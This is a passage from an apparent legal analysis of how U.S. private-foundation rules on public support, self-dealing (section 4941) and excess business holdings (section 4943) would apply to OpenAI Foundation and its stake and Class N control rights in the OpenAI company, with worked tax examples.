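Seventeen unrelated donors could supply even the largest of these sums by giving a little over $29 million each. The 2% cap rises with total support, so it would be about $30 million per donor after the dividend and the new gifts. This public support could come entirely from people who made their fortunes from OpenAI, including the Company's own employees and investors, because the section 170 test caps insiders' gifts but does not exclude them. The donors could also give shares.

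One large grant from a government or a publicly supported charity could raise the fraction enough, since the cap would not apply, though it would be strange for the country's richest charity to apply for one. The Company could not avoid the cap by giving to another charity and earmarking the gift for the Foundation.

The Foundation could also try the 10% fallback, since its fraction is about 11%, but its case would be weak. The fallback requires a continuous program of seeking public or government support, and OpenAI reported no fundraising expenses for 2024. OpenAI classed eight of its nine voting directors as independent, but related organizations paid each of them between about $53,000 and $144,000 that year. By 2026 almost all the directors also sat on the Company's board, which makes it hard to argue that they represent the broad interests of the public.

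The Foundation could point to its grants and the Company's free products. Its 2024 return lists free access to o1-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, among the year's accomplishments. The IRS might answer that the Company provides those products and that the Foundation mostly gives money to other organizations. A real public appeal and several directors with no connection to the Company would improve the Foundation's case, but the Foundation would have to make these changes before it needed to rely on them.

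Switching to section 509(a)(2) would not help. The $40 million of interest would bring investment income to 89% of support, above the maximum of one third. The $50 million gift would make the Company a substantial contributor, so none of its money would count as public support and the public share would be at most 9%.

The Foundation could try to become a supporting organization, which needs no public support of its own, but it would have to reorganize itself around one or more public charities. If it became what Schedule A calls a Type I organization, those charities would typically appoint a majority of its directors and through them control the choice of the Company's board. OpenAI would have to give outsiders control of the Company to keep a tax classification. A Type III organization has a looser connection to the charities it supports, but the section 4943 limit on business holdings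 still applies to it unless it is closely integrated with their work.

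## The ban on self-dealing in section 4941

Section 4941 penalizes most business dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, even those that benefit the foundation. It would apply to OpenAI Foundation only if the Foundation became a private foundation for all purposes, a hypothetical that Aprill considers in her paper on the Foundation's status.

### What the ban covers

The Internal Revenue Code's *§ 4941* lists six kinds of transaction between a private foundation and a disqualified person, and covers them whether they are direct or indirect:

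- selling, exchanging or leasing property, in either direction
- lending money or giving credit, in either direction
- supplying goods, services or facilities, in either direction
- paying an insider or reimbursing his expenses
- letting an insider receive, use or benefit from the foundation's income or assets
- agreeing to pay a government official, since officials above a certain rank count as insiders under this section

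The fifth item is the broadest. According to GiftLaw Pro's *Reg. 53.4941(d)-2 Specific Acts of Self-Dealing*, a copy of the Treasury regulation, it covers guaranteeing an insider's loan and, ordinarily, paying an insider's legal debt. If a director had signed a binding pledge of $20 million to a university, the foundation could not pay it, even though the money would go to charity.

A sale between a private foundation and one of its insiders is self-dealing under section 4941 even if the price is fair or favours the foundation. For example, if a director sells the foundation a building worth $10 million for $6 million, the sale is still self-dealing, although the foundation gains $4 million. A public charity, by contrast, may do business with its insiders on reasonable terms at fair value, according to Jesse Finfrock, who teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI has said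 that it requires contracts with the nonprofit to be at arm's length or better for the nonprofit. That policy suits a public charity but would not satisfy section 4941.

### The exceptions

The most important exception lets a private foundation pay insiders, including its own president, for personal services. The services must be reasonable and necessary for the foundation's charitable work, and the pay must not be excessive.

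The recipient can also be a firm. In the regulations' examples, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 53.4941(a)-1*, a foundation may pay a law firm in which two of its trustees are partners, or a bank that serves as its trustee. The foundation may not pay a major donor to make 100 microscopes at any price, because it would be buying goods.

Several other exceptions could matter to OpenAI:

- An insider can lend the foundation money without interest, or give it free goods, services or office space, if the foundation uses them only for charitable purposes.
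- A foundation can supply insiders with something it also offers the public, on the same terms, if supplying it is part of its charitable work. A foundation that publishes an educational magazine can sell a director a copy at the cover price.
- A company that is an insider can buy back or exchange the foundation's shares if it offers every holder of that class the same terms and pays at least market value.
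- A foundation can sell shares on a stock exchange to a buyer who turns out to be an insider, if neither side knew who the other was and the sale met certain limits.

The ban also does not apply if the other party becomes an insider only because of the transaction itself.

### The taxes

The insider pays most of the taxes under section 4941, and the managers who took part may owe a smaller amount. The foundation does not pay these taxes. Congress doubled the first-tier rates and the managers' caps in 2006.

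| | Insider | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| First tier | 10% of the amount involved for each year or part of a year | 5% for each year or part of a year, up to $20,000 per transaction |
| Second tier, if nobody corrects the transaction in time | 200% of the amount involved | 50% for managers who refuse to agree to the correction, up to $20,000 per transaction |

An insider owes the first tax even if he did not know that the transaction was self-dealing, unless he is a government official. Managers owe their own tax only if they knew it was self-dealing, acted willfully and had no reasonable cause. A reasoned written opinion from a lawyer, even one who works for the foundation, ordinarily protects a manager if the opinion turns out to be wrong, but it does not protect the insider on the other side of the deal.

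Suppose a director buys Company shares from the Foundation for their market value of $100 million on 2 January 2030 and returns them in June 2031. The director owes $10 million in tax for each of the two years, $20 million in total. The managers' tax would be $10 million without the cap, but the directors who knowingly approved the sale together owe only $20,000.

To correct the sale, the director has to return the shares, and he gets back no more than the $100 million he paid. If the shares are worth $300 million by then, the Foundation gets the gain. If he has already sold them to an outsider for $300 million and they are worth no more than that now, he owes the Foundation $200 million.

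The director has until the IRS assesses the first tax or mails him a notice that he owes it, whichever comes first. If he misses that deadline, the 200% tax applies to the highest value the shares reached in the meantime. If the shares peaked at $300 million, he would owe $600 million, six times what he paid for them. Shares in a fast-growing AI company are therefore especially risky for an insider to buy from a foundation.

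### Who at OpenAI would be a disqualified person

All the Foundation's directors and officers would be foundation managers, and therefore disqualified persons. OpenAI's 2024 return lists Sam Altman as director, president and chief executive, so he would qualify as both a director and an officer. A Company executive with no role at the Foundation, however senior, would not be a foundation manager.

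The self-dealing ban covers a director's outside business if the Foundation's insiders together hold more than 35% of the business's votes. Running a company that is an OpenAI customer, as David Vélez and Robin Vince do, is not enough to bring that company under the ban.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years. He would be a disqualified person if his gifts ever made him a substantial contributor. Whether they did depends on how much he gave, when, and how much the charity had received from all donors by the end of each of those years. Early donors easily exceed the 2% threshold because total contributions are still small.

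Musk's later break with OpenAI would not end the status, because the ten-year wait would still apply. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4946*, family members' gifts and management roles also count. If the last gift came in 2020 and neither Musk nor his family had a later role, the status could end no earlier than the close of 2030. His gifts would also have to be insignificant compared with another donor's. A very large gift from the Company could help him meet this condition.

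The Company could become a disqualified person by giving the Foundation enough money to count as a substantial contributor. If the Foundation had received $150 million from other donors over its life, a gift of about $3.1 million would be enough. Applying this test requires knowing whether the Company has ever made such a gift and whether the recapitalization was really an exchange. If the Foundation's new shares were a gift from the Company, the Company is already a substantial contributor.

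It could also qualify without giving anything if insiders together held more than 35% of its voting power. The Foundation's own 26% would not count toward that 35%. According to GiftLaw Pro's *Reg. 53.4946-1 Definitions and Special Rules*, votes that someone holds only as a director or trustee do not count either, so the Foundation's shares would not count as its directors' shares.

Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI's for-profit side, but an investment in a company is not a gift to the charity. Microsoft would be a disqualified person if it had given the charity itself enough to be a substantial contributor. Its stake of roughly 27% would then count toward the 35% limit, and the Company would also be a disqualified person if other disqualified persons held a little over 8%.

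Microsoft could also be a disqualified person through the Company, as the owner of more than 20% of a substantial contributor. For a corporation, the Internal Revenue Code's *§ 4946* measures that 20% by total combined voting power. Microsoft held more than 20% of the stock at the recapitalization, but its share of the votes is harder to measure. The Foundation alone appoints the Company's directors, and other shareholders can vote only to remove them. If the IRS measured voting power by the power to choose directors, Microsoft might have almost none. A firm answer would depend on Microsoft's current holding, the exact votes its shares carry, and how much weight to give the Class N stock.

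### The Company buys back the Foundation's shares

A buyback is a sale of property, so it is self-dealing if the Company is a disqualified person and no exception applies. If the Company is not a disqualified person, the Foundation can sell to it. A low price could still be a problem because it would shift value from the Foundation to the remaining shareholders, some of whom may be insiders.

If the Company is a disqualified person, the exception for corporate transactions would apply only if the Company made the same genuine offer to everyone who holds the same class of shares. Paying the Foundation in bonds and other holders in cash would raise doubts about equal treatment. The bonds would also be a problem if the Foundation still held them in the next tax year, because it would then be lending money to a disqualified person.

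An equal offer could be expensive. If the Company wanted to buy $10 billion of shares from the Foundation, which owns 26%, and every holder sold in the same proportion, the Company would need about $38.5 billion. The Foundation would still own 26% afterward, so the sale would not help if its purpose was to reduce that percentage. The exception works better if most other shareholders would rather keep their shares.

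The other risk is that the Foundation receives too little for its shares. The tax would then normally apply to their full value, but if a competent outsider with nothing to gain from the valuation had valued them using a generally accepted method, it would apply only to the shortfall. If the Company bought shares worth $10 billion for $9.5 billion, such a valuation would reduce the first tax from $1 billion a year to $50 million. Aguilar and Bracy's complaint that no independent appraiser confirmed the price in the recapitalization would therefore matter much more in a buyback by a disqualified person. The recapitalization was outside section 4941 because the Foundation was a public charity when it took place.

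A buyback of ordinary shares would probably be lawful if all holders received the same offer and the price rested on a good outside valuation. The Class N stock would be much harder to buy back. The exception can apply to a class with only one holder, but the Foundation would have to receive full value and do at least as well as the holders of other classes. To establish full value, someone would have to put a price on the power to choose the Company's board.

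### The Foundation sells in a public offering

Ordinary investors are not disqualified persons, so the Foundation could sell its shares to the public. In a typical offering, however, banks buy the shares and then resell them. If one of those banks were a disqualified person, the Foundation's sale to it would be self-dealing. The exception for personal services covers a broker who sells on the Foundation's behalf, but not a dealer who buys the shares and resells them. A bank would not be a disqualified person just because its chief executive sat on the Foundation's board.

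The exception for anonymous trades would not apply to the offering itself. It requires a sale through a stockbroker, in the ordinary course of business, under normal exchange procedures. The block also cannot be larger than the stock's average daily trading volume over the previous four weeks, and newly listed shares have no trading history. The Foundation should therefore choose banks that are not insiders and make sure the banks do not set aside its shares for its directors or major donors. If it does both, the sale should be lawful.

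Later sales on the exchange could use the exception. If an average day's trading came to $2 billion, the Foundation could sell $20 billion of shares in ten or more blocks, even if a director happened to be an anonymous buyer. It could not arrange a private sale to the same director, even at a price above the market. It also could not time its sales to try to move the share price for an insider's benefit.

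### The Foundation uses the Company's staff or computing

Private foundations often depend on the staff and offices of a related company. OpenAI's return for 2024 reports only one employee, so the Foundation may well have needed outside help with its grants. The return also reports no business transactions large enough to disclose with directors, major donors or companies they control. The Foundation has since begun to give away far more money, and the facts needed now are who does the work, who owns the computers and what the Foundation pays for them.

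The Foundation can pay the Company a normal price if the Company is not a disqualified person. If it is one, the safest arrangement is for the Company to provide help such as staff, office space and computing for free, with the Foundation using it only for charitable purposes. The Foundation could still pay an outside firm for insurance or maintenance, as long as none of the money went to a disqualified person.

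The Foundation could probably pay the Company a reasonable fee for the work of its lawyers or accountants, because that work resembles the professional services in the regulations' examples. It probably could not buy computing from the Company, even at cost, because computing looks more like the microscopes.

The regulations, as posted on CustomsMobile, include an old example that closely resembles this case. In 1964, a foundation and one of its insiders agreed to share time on a computer owned by the insider's son's company. The foundation used it to analyze its grants, the insider used it for his business, and both paid a normal hourly rate. This was lawful only because Congress had allowed existing sharing arrangements to continue until the end of 1979, so a foundation could not use that relief today.

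Grants to other charities raise a related problem, since a charity might spend its grant on OpenAI's products. The IRS's *Private foundations* describes a ruling about a foundation that financed building projects by public charities. Some contractors and suppliers were customers of a bank that was an insider. The IRS did not treat this as self-dealing, because the charities alone chose whom to hire. By the same reasoning, a Foundation grant would probably be safe if the recipient could choose any AI company. A grant that the recipient had to spend on ChatGPT would be much riskier if the Company was a disqualified person.

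### Indirect self-dealing and the Class N stock

Section 4941 also covers indirect self-dealing, which is a transaction between a disqualified person and an organization that the foundation controls. The IRS says the rule is meant to stop people from doing through another organization what they could not do with the foundation directly.

The IRS's *§ 53.4941(d)–1 Definition of self-dealing* (2012) gives the example of a foundation that elects most of a company's board. Two of the foundation's managers own 40% of a second company, which plans to build a country club. The first company lends the second $4 million. The loan is self-dealing because the foundation controls the lender, even though the foundation itself has lent nothing.

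For a loan, the tax applies to the interest rather than the principal. A $4 million loan at 5% would carry $200,000 in interest a year, and the first tax, at 10%, would be $20,000. But the regulations treat an outstanding loan as a new act of self-dealing at the start of each tax year, so the taxes accumulate until someone repays the loan.

Under the regulation, a foundation controls an organization if the foundation or its managers, using only their own votes or positions, can require the organization to enter into the transaction. Control in fact is enough, even without a majority of the votes, and so is a veto over the organization's actions if it covers that kind of transaction. In some cases the foundation's votes are added to those of the insider on the other side of the deal. One example combines a foundation's 20% with 16% from a major donor and 15% from his son, for a total of 51%.

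The Foundation would not need anyone else's votes, because its Class N stock lets it appoint and remove the Company's directors.

OpenAI could answer that choosing directors is not the same as requiring them to sign a particular contract, since directors have their own legal duties and the Foundation cannot simply order them to buy from a certain supplier. But this argument is difficult to make because in both of the regulation's examples, the power to elect a majority of the board is enough to establish control. The Class N stock would therefore very probably bring the Company's contracts with insiders within the ban.

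The Foundation's vetoes alone would support a narrower claim. Its right to approve a sale of the Company's material assets could matter if an insider wanted to buy them. But its power to halt a model's release, which Not For Private Gain lists among the Foundation's most important rights, is barely relevant to an ordinary supply contract.

Selling the ordinary shares would not free the Company to deal with insiders, because the Foundation would still choose the board. The Foundation would have to give up that power, which lets it protect the mission. The Company's contracts with everyone else would be unaffected.

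### The Company contracts with a director's firm

If a Foundation director owned 40% of the voting shares of a firm that makes cooling equipment for data centers, the firm would be a disqualified person. If the Company then bought $100 million of equipment from the firm, the purchase would be indirect self-dealing unless an exception applied, because the Foundation controls the Company. The firm would owe $10 million in tax for each year or part of a year until it corrected the sale, and $200 million more if it did not do so in time.

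If the director owned 30%, the firm would be an insider only if other insiders held more than another 5%.

The exception for personal services applies to a foundation and to the companies it controls. The Company could therefore pay its chief executive a reasonable salary or hire a law firm that a director owned. The exception would not cover the cooling equipment.

A separate exception covers existing business relationships if three conditions are met. First, the relationship must have begun before dealings between the two parties counted as self-dealing. Second, the terms must be at least as good for the Company as those of an arm's-length deal. Third, either dealing with anyone else would have caused the Company severe economic hardship, or the Company's product is so unusual that the insider could not reasonably have bought it from anyone else.

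In the regulation's example, a foundation controls a computer manufacturer that has bought a patented part from an insider since 1965. No other supplier makes a similar part, so the manufacturer can keep buying it. The Company could make the same argument if it had bought the cooling equipment for years before the director joined the board and could not replace it without severe hardship. A new contract for equipment that several firms make would probably be self-dealing. The director could avoid the problem by leaving the Foundation's board or by selling enough shares to cut the insiders' total to 35%.

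Sales in the other direction might be easier to defend. If the director's firm bought ChatGPT subscriptions at the public price, the Company could rely on the exception for products open to everyone. That exception requires a substantial number of users who are not insiders, and ChatGPT easily qualifies with millions. But the Company would also have to show that selling the product was part of the Foundation's charitable work. If it could not, it might have to rely on an exception for ordinary retail sales, which covers only $5,000 a year for each insider.

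### What a gift from the Company could do to Microsoft's contracts

Microsoft's contracts to sell cloud computing to the Company could be the largest at risk. Those sales would become indirect self-dealing if Microsoft were a disqualified person and no exception applied. A gift from the Company to the Foundation could be enough to make Microsoft a disqualified person if Microsoft held more than 20% of the Company's voting power.

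If Microsoft sold the Company $10 billion of computing in a year, Microsoft would owe $1 billion in first-tier tax for each year or part of a year until the sale was corrected. The second-tier tax would be $20 billion.

Microsoft could argue that it supplied OpenAI long before section 4941 applied. It would still have to show that the terms were fair to the Company and that the Company could not have used another supplier without severe hardship. The hardship would become more difficult to prove as the Company bought more computing from Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft's best defence might be that the Class N stock leaves it with less than 20% of the voting power.

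The gift could cause these problems even if the Company made it while the Foundation was still a public charity. A gift in 2026 would count until at least the end of 2036. The Company could avoid this by making grants to other charities itself, and the Foundation could fund its own grants by selling shares to outsiders.

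## The limit on business holdings in section 4943

Section 4943 limits how much of a single business a private foundation and its insiders may own together. The foundation pays the tax for exceeding this limit, but it does not pay the taxes on self-dealing. Both the limit and the self-dealing ban would apply to OpenAI Foundation only if it became a private foundation for all purposes.

### The formula

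Under the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4943*, the basic rule for a corporation is:

permitted holdings = 20% of the voting stock − the percentage that disqualified persons own

The result cannot fall below zero. Anything the foundation holds beyond it is an excess business holding, which the foundation would have to transfer to people who are not disqualified persons to comply. In an example in the regulations printed by the IRS (2010), a foundation holds 30 of a company's 100 votes, and its only two insiders together hold 10. The foundation may keep 10 votes, so its excess is 20. If the insiders had held nothing, the excess would have been 10.

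For a partnership, the limit applies to the share of profits instead of voting stock. The limit does not cover a functionally related business, whose own work serves the charity's purpose, or a company that gets at least 95% of its income from passive sources such as dividends and rent. Section 4943(g) also exempts certain companies that a foundation owns outright.

Shares that an insider owns through another entity count too. If a Foundation director owned 30% of the votes in an investment company that held 10% of OpenAI Group PBC, she would count as the owner of 3%, and the Foundation's permitted holding would fall to 17%. The calculation is generally based on her share of the investment company's voting stock, according to CustomsMobile. Shareholders of a company that actively runs its own business generally do not count as owners of the shares it holds, so a director with Microsoft shares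 would not count as owning part of Microsoft's stake.

Section 4943 limits a foundation's voting power far more than its economic stake, because nonvoting stock has no percentage limit as long as disqualified persons hold no more than 20% of the votes. For example, a foundation whose disqualified persons hold 5% of a company's voting stock could own another 15% of that stock and every nonvoting share the company has issued.

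The limit rises from 20% to 35% if the foundation proves to the IRS that unrelated people have effective control of the company, meaning the real power to direct its management and policies. An outside group that has regularly elected most of the board would have that power, but many small shareholders probably would not. In Revenue Ruling 81-111, the IRS considered a company whose remaining shares belonged to many individuals. None of them could direct management alone, and they had no agreement to vote together, so it is hard to identify an outsider with effective control. OpenAI Foundation could not use the 35% limit while it appoints the Company's board.

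### The 2% rule and the Huang family's Nvidia shares

A foundation may keep up to 2% of a company's votes and up to 2% of the value of all its shares, however much the foundation's insiders own. Closely related private foundations must add their holdings together. A foundation that exceeds either limit loses the protection completely. If a founder owns half of a company and his foundation owns 3%, the foundation's entire 3% is excess.

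The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, held about 59 million Nvidia shares worth roughly $9.7 billion, according to Mint. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares outstanding, so the foundation's stake is about a quarter of 1%. The foundation could keep these shares even if the Huang family owned most of Nvidia. At the same share price, it could hold about $80 billion of Nvidia stock before reaching 2%.

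The OpenAI Foundation's stake is far too large for this rule. Two percent of the Company would have been worth about $11 billion at the end of 2025.

### The taxes

A foundation with excess holdings owes a tax of 10% of their value for each tax year. The rate used to be 5%, which the regulations' examples still use. The tax is based on the excess holdings on the day in the year when they were largest. If they were equally large on several days, the foundation must use the highest value from those days.

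An example in CustomsMobile's *General rule; purpose* shows why selling part of the excess early in the year may not reduce the tax. A foundation starts the year with 100 excess shares worth $100 each and sells 70 of them on 28 February, when the price is $120. By December the price has fallen to $80. The foundation still owes tax on all 100 shares, valued at $120 each. At the current rate, the tax is $1,200.

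If the foundation still has excess holdings when the IRS assesses the 10% tax or mails a notice that it is due, the foundation owes a second tax of 200% of the excess. The IRS will cancel this second tax if the foundation eliminates the excess during a correction period, according to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*. It may also cancel the 10% tax if the foundation had reasonable cause and did not willfully neglect the rule.

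### The simple calculation: six points over the limit

If every ordinary share in the Company carries one vote and no disqualified person owns any, the 26% that the Foundation held at the recapitalization was six percentage points above the limit. If that 26% was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, each point was worth about $5.4 billion and the excess about $32.4 billion.

The first tax would be about $3.2 billion a year, almost 80 times what the Foundation granted to charities in 2025. The second would be about $64.7 billion. Paying it would use up 12 percentage points of the Foundation's 26% stake in the Company, leaving it with 14%.

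Shares held by disqualified persons would increase the Foundation's excess holdings. If they held 3%, the Foundation would be nine points, or about $48.5 billion, over the limit. If Microsoft were a disqualified person, its stake of roughly 27% would reduce the Foundation's permitted holding to zero. The Foundation's entire $140.2 billion stake would then be excess, and the second tax would be twice that amount. Most Company employees are not disqualified persons, so their shares would not add to the excess.

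The Foundation could remove the six excess points by selling them to outside investors or giving them to unrelated public charities. If it used shares to meet its $25 billion spending commitment, it would remove about 4.6 points without selling anything. A sale to one of its own directors would not reduce the excess and would be self-dealing.

A buyback by the Company would have to be larger, because the shares it bought would no longer be outstanding and each remaining share would represent a slightly bigger percentage. The Foundation would have to give up 7.5 percentage points, worth about $40.4 billion, to get down to 20%.

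The Foundation could instead exchange the same 7.5 points for nonvoting shares. This might be the cheapest solution, because the Foundation would keep almost all of its wealth. But if the Company were a disqualified person, the exchange would have to meet the same equal-offer condition as a buyback.

### Why Class N stock changes the calculation

The simple calculation has a serious weakness, because the regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors, and the ordinary shares do not appear to elect the Company's directors. In an IRS example, one class of shares elects three directors and another elects five. A foundation that owns 20% of the first class and none of the second holds 20% of three-eighths of the voting power, or 7.5%.

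Only the Foundation can appoint the Company's directors, through its Class N stock, so under the regulations' method it would hold 100% of the voting stock and exceed the limit by 80 percentage points. The other shareholders' power to remove a director by a two-thirds vote probably would not change this, because removing a director is not the same as electing one.

If only Class N stock elects directors, the excess would be 80% of the Class N stock rather than 80% of the whole $140.2 billion stake. The statute defines the excess as what the foundation would have to give up to comply, and selling ordinary shares would not reduce the Foundation's voting percentage. Those shares would count as nonvoting stock, and the Foundation could keep all of them as long as insiders held no more than 20% of the votes.

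The dollar amount would then depend on the value of the power to choose the Company's board. The regulations use the estate tax valuation rules, under which value is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Nobody has sold a comparable right in a company this large, so the Class N values in the table are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Excess | First tax, per year | Second tax |
|---|---|---|---|
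| Ordinary shares carry the votes; insiders own none | $32.4 billion | $3.2 billion | $64.7 billion |
| Ordinary shares carry the votes; Microsoft is an insider with 27% | $140.2 billion | $14.0 billion | $280.4 billion |
| Class N carries all the votes and is worth $10 billion | $8 billion | $0.8 billion | $16 billion |
| Class N carries all the votes and is worth $100 billion | $80 billion | $8 billion | $160 billion |

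The tax on Class N would exceed the tax in the simple calculation only if the stock were worth more than about $40 billion, or 7.5% of the Company's value at the end of 2025. A buyer might pay that much for control of a leading AI company, but might also pay much less, because the directors the buyer appointed would still owe legal duties to the Company and have to follow its mission.

It is unclear whether the Company's Class B stock can vote on directors. The California Attorney General's memorandum exempts some Class B shares from the Foundation's veto over new voting stock, which suggests that Class B might have a vote in some circumstances. If it has one now, the Foundation holds less than 100% of the voting stock. If it would gain one only after some uncertain event, the regulations treat it as nonvoting until then.

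### What the Foundation would have to give up

If Class N carries the votes, the Foundation's problem is its control of the board rather than the size of its investment. Selling all its ordinary shares would leave that control intact, as Aguilar and Bracy point out, so the sale would not bring the Foundation into compliance with section 4943. The Foundation would not meet the 2% rule either, because it would still hold far more than 2% of the votes.

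Selling four-fifths of the Class N stock would satisfy the formula, but the buyers could then outvote the Foundation and choose the whole board. Giving the stock to a friendly nonprofit on condition that it reappoint the same directors would not work either, because the regulations treat a foundation as still owning stock it has transferred with conditions that prevent the new owner from freely using it.

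The Company could instead rewrite the Class N rights so that the stock elects only some of the directors. A foundation in the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201737003* (2017) also owned a class of shares that elected a set number of directors, and it wanted to hold no more than 20% of the voting stock. Such rulings apply only to the taxpayer who requests them, but this one shows how a foundation can plan around the rule.

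On a board of nine, the Foundation could appoint only one director, since two would be 22%. The ordinary shareholders would presumably elect the other eight, and the Foundation's 26% of the ordinary shares would then carry votes:

- Its one appointed director gives it 11.1% of the voting stock.
- Its 26% of the votes for the other eight directors gives it another 23.1%.
- The total is 34.2%, still 14.2 points over the limit.

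To comply, the Foundation would have to cut its ordinary shares to 10% of the class or exchange enough of them for nonvoting shares. Even if it gave up Class N altogether and the ordinary shares then elected the whole board, it would hold 26% of the votes, six percentage points over the limit. The simple calculation may therefore describe what the Foundation would still have to sell after giving up control.

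The Foundation could perhaps comply with section 4943 while keeping its vetoes and its safety committee's power to delay a model. The regulations measure voting power in the normal way even when a charter amendment or other unusual step requires more than a majority vote. By analogy, a right to block changes to the Company's mission or a sale of the business should not count as voting stock. The safety committee's power comes from a contract and the committee's mandate, not from a vote for directors. However, a broad enough set of vetoes could still give the Foundation control under the self-dealing rules.

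The California memorandum requires the Foundation to give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the Company or to a charter amendment that ends its sole right to appoint directors. The Attorney General could investigate the change or challenge it in court, but the notice does not by itself give him a veto.

### The right to more shares

The Foundation's rights to additional Company shares, which it valued at about $26.8 billion, would not count toward the limit because the regulations do not treat warrants and options as equity interests.

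The warrant would matter for the limit when it was exercised for shares. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price, so exercising it would probably be a purchase. A foundation that buys its way over the limit generally gets no time to sell before the tax applies.

Suppose that in 2040 the Foundation held 19% of a Company worth $5 trillion, and each ordinary share carried one vote. If the warrant gave it new shares equal to 3% of the enlarged Company, it would hold about 21.4%. The excess would be worth about $72 billion, and the first tax would be about $7 billion. The Foundation could avoid the tax by selling enough ordinary shares beforehand. If the ordinary shares still had no vote for directors, the new shares would not create an excess.

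### Dilution below 20%

The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since the recapitalization. The Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI secured $122 billion from investors at a valuation of about $852 billion, including the new money. If the whole amount bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, the investors received 14.3% of the Company and the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. At that valuation, a 22.3% stake would be worth about $190 billion and a 26% stake about $222 billion. Not For Private Gain's estimate of close to $200 billion is nearer to the lower figure.

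On the simple calculation, the Foundation would then exceed the limit by only 2.3 percentage points, or about $19 billion. The Company would have to increase its share count by another 11.4% to bring the Foundation down to 20%. If investors valued the Company at $1 trillion before a public offering, it would have to sell about $114 billion of new shares. One offering might not be enough, but shares issued to employees and in later funding rounds would also reduce the Foundation's percentage.

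Dilution could eliminate the excess holdings without the Foundation selling anything. According to CustomsMobile, the period that leads to the 200% tax ends when the excess is gone. But new ordinary shares would not reduce the Foundation's power to appoint directors, so dilution would not help if Class N carries the votes.

Buybacks from other investors, by contrast, increase the Foundation's percentage. If the Foundation held exactly 20% and the Company bought back a tenth of its shares from other investors, the Foundation would hold 22.2%. It would have five years to sell the excess.

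### The ordinary deadlines

The time a foundation has to sell depends on how it went over the limit. For five years after a foundation receives shares as a gift or bequest, the law treats them as belonging to a disqualified person instead of the foundation. CustomsMobile's *Five-year period to dispose of gifts, bequests, etc* gives the example of a foundation that receives shares from a donor on 4 January 1985 and has until 3 January 1990 before they can count against it.

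The IRS can give a foundation another five years to sell holdings from an unusually large gift or bequest if they are diverse or have a complex corporate structure. The foundation must show that it tried hard to sell and could not have sold except at well below market value. It must also send the IRS and the state attorney general a plan for selling the rest before the first five years end. In *Private Letter Ruling 202503009* (2025), the IRS granted the extra time to a foundation that had inherited businesses from its founder's estate.

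If an insider's purchase pushes the foundation over the limit, the foundation has only 90 days to dispose of the excess, starting when it knows, or should know, of the purchase. If the Foundation held exactly 20% of the votes and one of its directors bought 1% of the Company, the Foundation would have to dispose of one percentage point of its own holding. The director could not fix this by reselling the shares, because insiders' sales during the 90 days do not count under the regulations. Foundations therefore need to keep track of what their insiders own. In one example in the regulations, a foundation sends its insiders a questionnaire every year and follows up if they do not reply.

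### The deadline for a charity that already owns the shares

Neither the 90-day rule nor the five-year rule explicitly covers a public charity that already owns too much of a company when it becomes a private foundation. The difference between the two periods would be large for OpenAI Foundation. If it became a private foundation for all purposes on 1 January 2030, a 90-day period would end around the start of April 2030, while a five-year period would run through the end of 2034.

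The wording fits the 90-day period somewhat better. That period starts when a foundation learns of "the event which caused it to have such excess business holdings," and a change of tax class could be such an event. The five-year rule requires a change in the holdings themselves, but the Foundation would own the same shares on 1 January as it did the day before.

The Foundation would still have a reasonable argument for the five-year period. The regulations sometimes give a foundation five years when it has acquired nothing, as when a company buys back other investors' shares. The longer period also protects foundations that did not exceed the limit by buying shares, and a charity that loses its status because of a dividend has a similar claim to that protection. But unlike a buyback, a change of tax class does not alter the foundation's percentage of the company.

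The IRS could also count the five years from 28 October 2025, when the Foundation received its shares. The period would then end in October 2030, less than ten months after the change of class. This reading is weaker because the Foundation was a public charity in 2025, so the shares could not have given it excess business holdings then.

The Foundation should plan for 90 days unless the IRS rules that it can have longer. It could not count on the five-year extension, which is available only for gifts and bequests. To protect its public support fraction, the Foundation would want to describe the recapitalization as an exchange, but that would make the extension difficult to claim and might even lead the IRS to treat the shares as purchased.

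The Foundation would have warning before the 90 days began, because section 4943 does not apply while a charity is a private foundation only for limited purposes. If the Foundation failed for 2028, it could sell shares throughout 2029 without owing this tax. Investors agreed to put $122 billion into the Company in a single round, so a private sale of $32.4 billion seems possible, though a seller with a deadline might have to accept a lower price.

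The regulations extend the 90-day period for any time when securities laws prevent a sale, but they do not mention contracts that prevent one. Banks that manage a public offering usually ask large shareholders to promise not to sell for several months afterward, and that promise probably would not extend the deadline. The Foundation should negotiate an exception before it signs such an agreement.

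### Donor-advised funds and supporting organizations

The limit also applies to some charitable funds and organizations that are not private foundations. For a donor-advised fund, the disqualified persons are the donors and advisers, their families and companies they control. Suppose a founder owns 30% of an AI start-up and gives 5% of the company to her fund. She still owns 25%, so the fund's permitted holding is zero. The fund has five years to get rid of the 5% or at least reduce it to 2%.

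OpenAI Foundation could not rely on such a fund to hold its excess shares permanently. If it gave six percentage points to a fund and kept the right to advise on them, the Foundation would be a disqualified person for that fund. Its remaining 20% would use up the fund's whole allowance on the simple calculation, so the fund would have to sell the donated shares within five years.

The limit covers the less closely integrated Type III supporting organizations. It also covers supporting organizations that share supervision with a supported charity and accept gifts from people who control that charity. The IRS can exempt a supporting organization from the limit if its holdings are consistent with its charitable purpose. The U.S. Code gives the IRS no equivalent general power to exempt a private foundation.

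## When a company counts as part of the charity's own work

Section 4943 limits a private foundation's holdings only in a "business enterprise". The *Internal Revenue Code* excludes functionally related businesses from that term because their own work serves the foundation's charitable purpose. The Treasury regulation *Business enterprise; definition* also excludes program-related investments, which a foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose and not to earn income.

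Either exclusion would be very valuable to OpenAI Foundation if it became a private foundation, because its excess holdings were worth about $32.4 billion on the simple calculation. If the Company were a functionally related business, the excess would be zero and the Foundation could keep both its ordinary shares and its Class N stock, though the self-dealing ban would still apply. The two classifications also affect how much a foundation must pay out each year.

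### What makes a business functionally related

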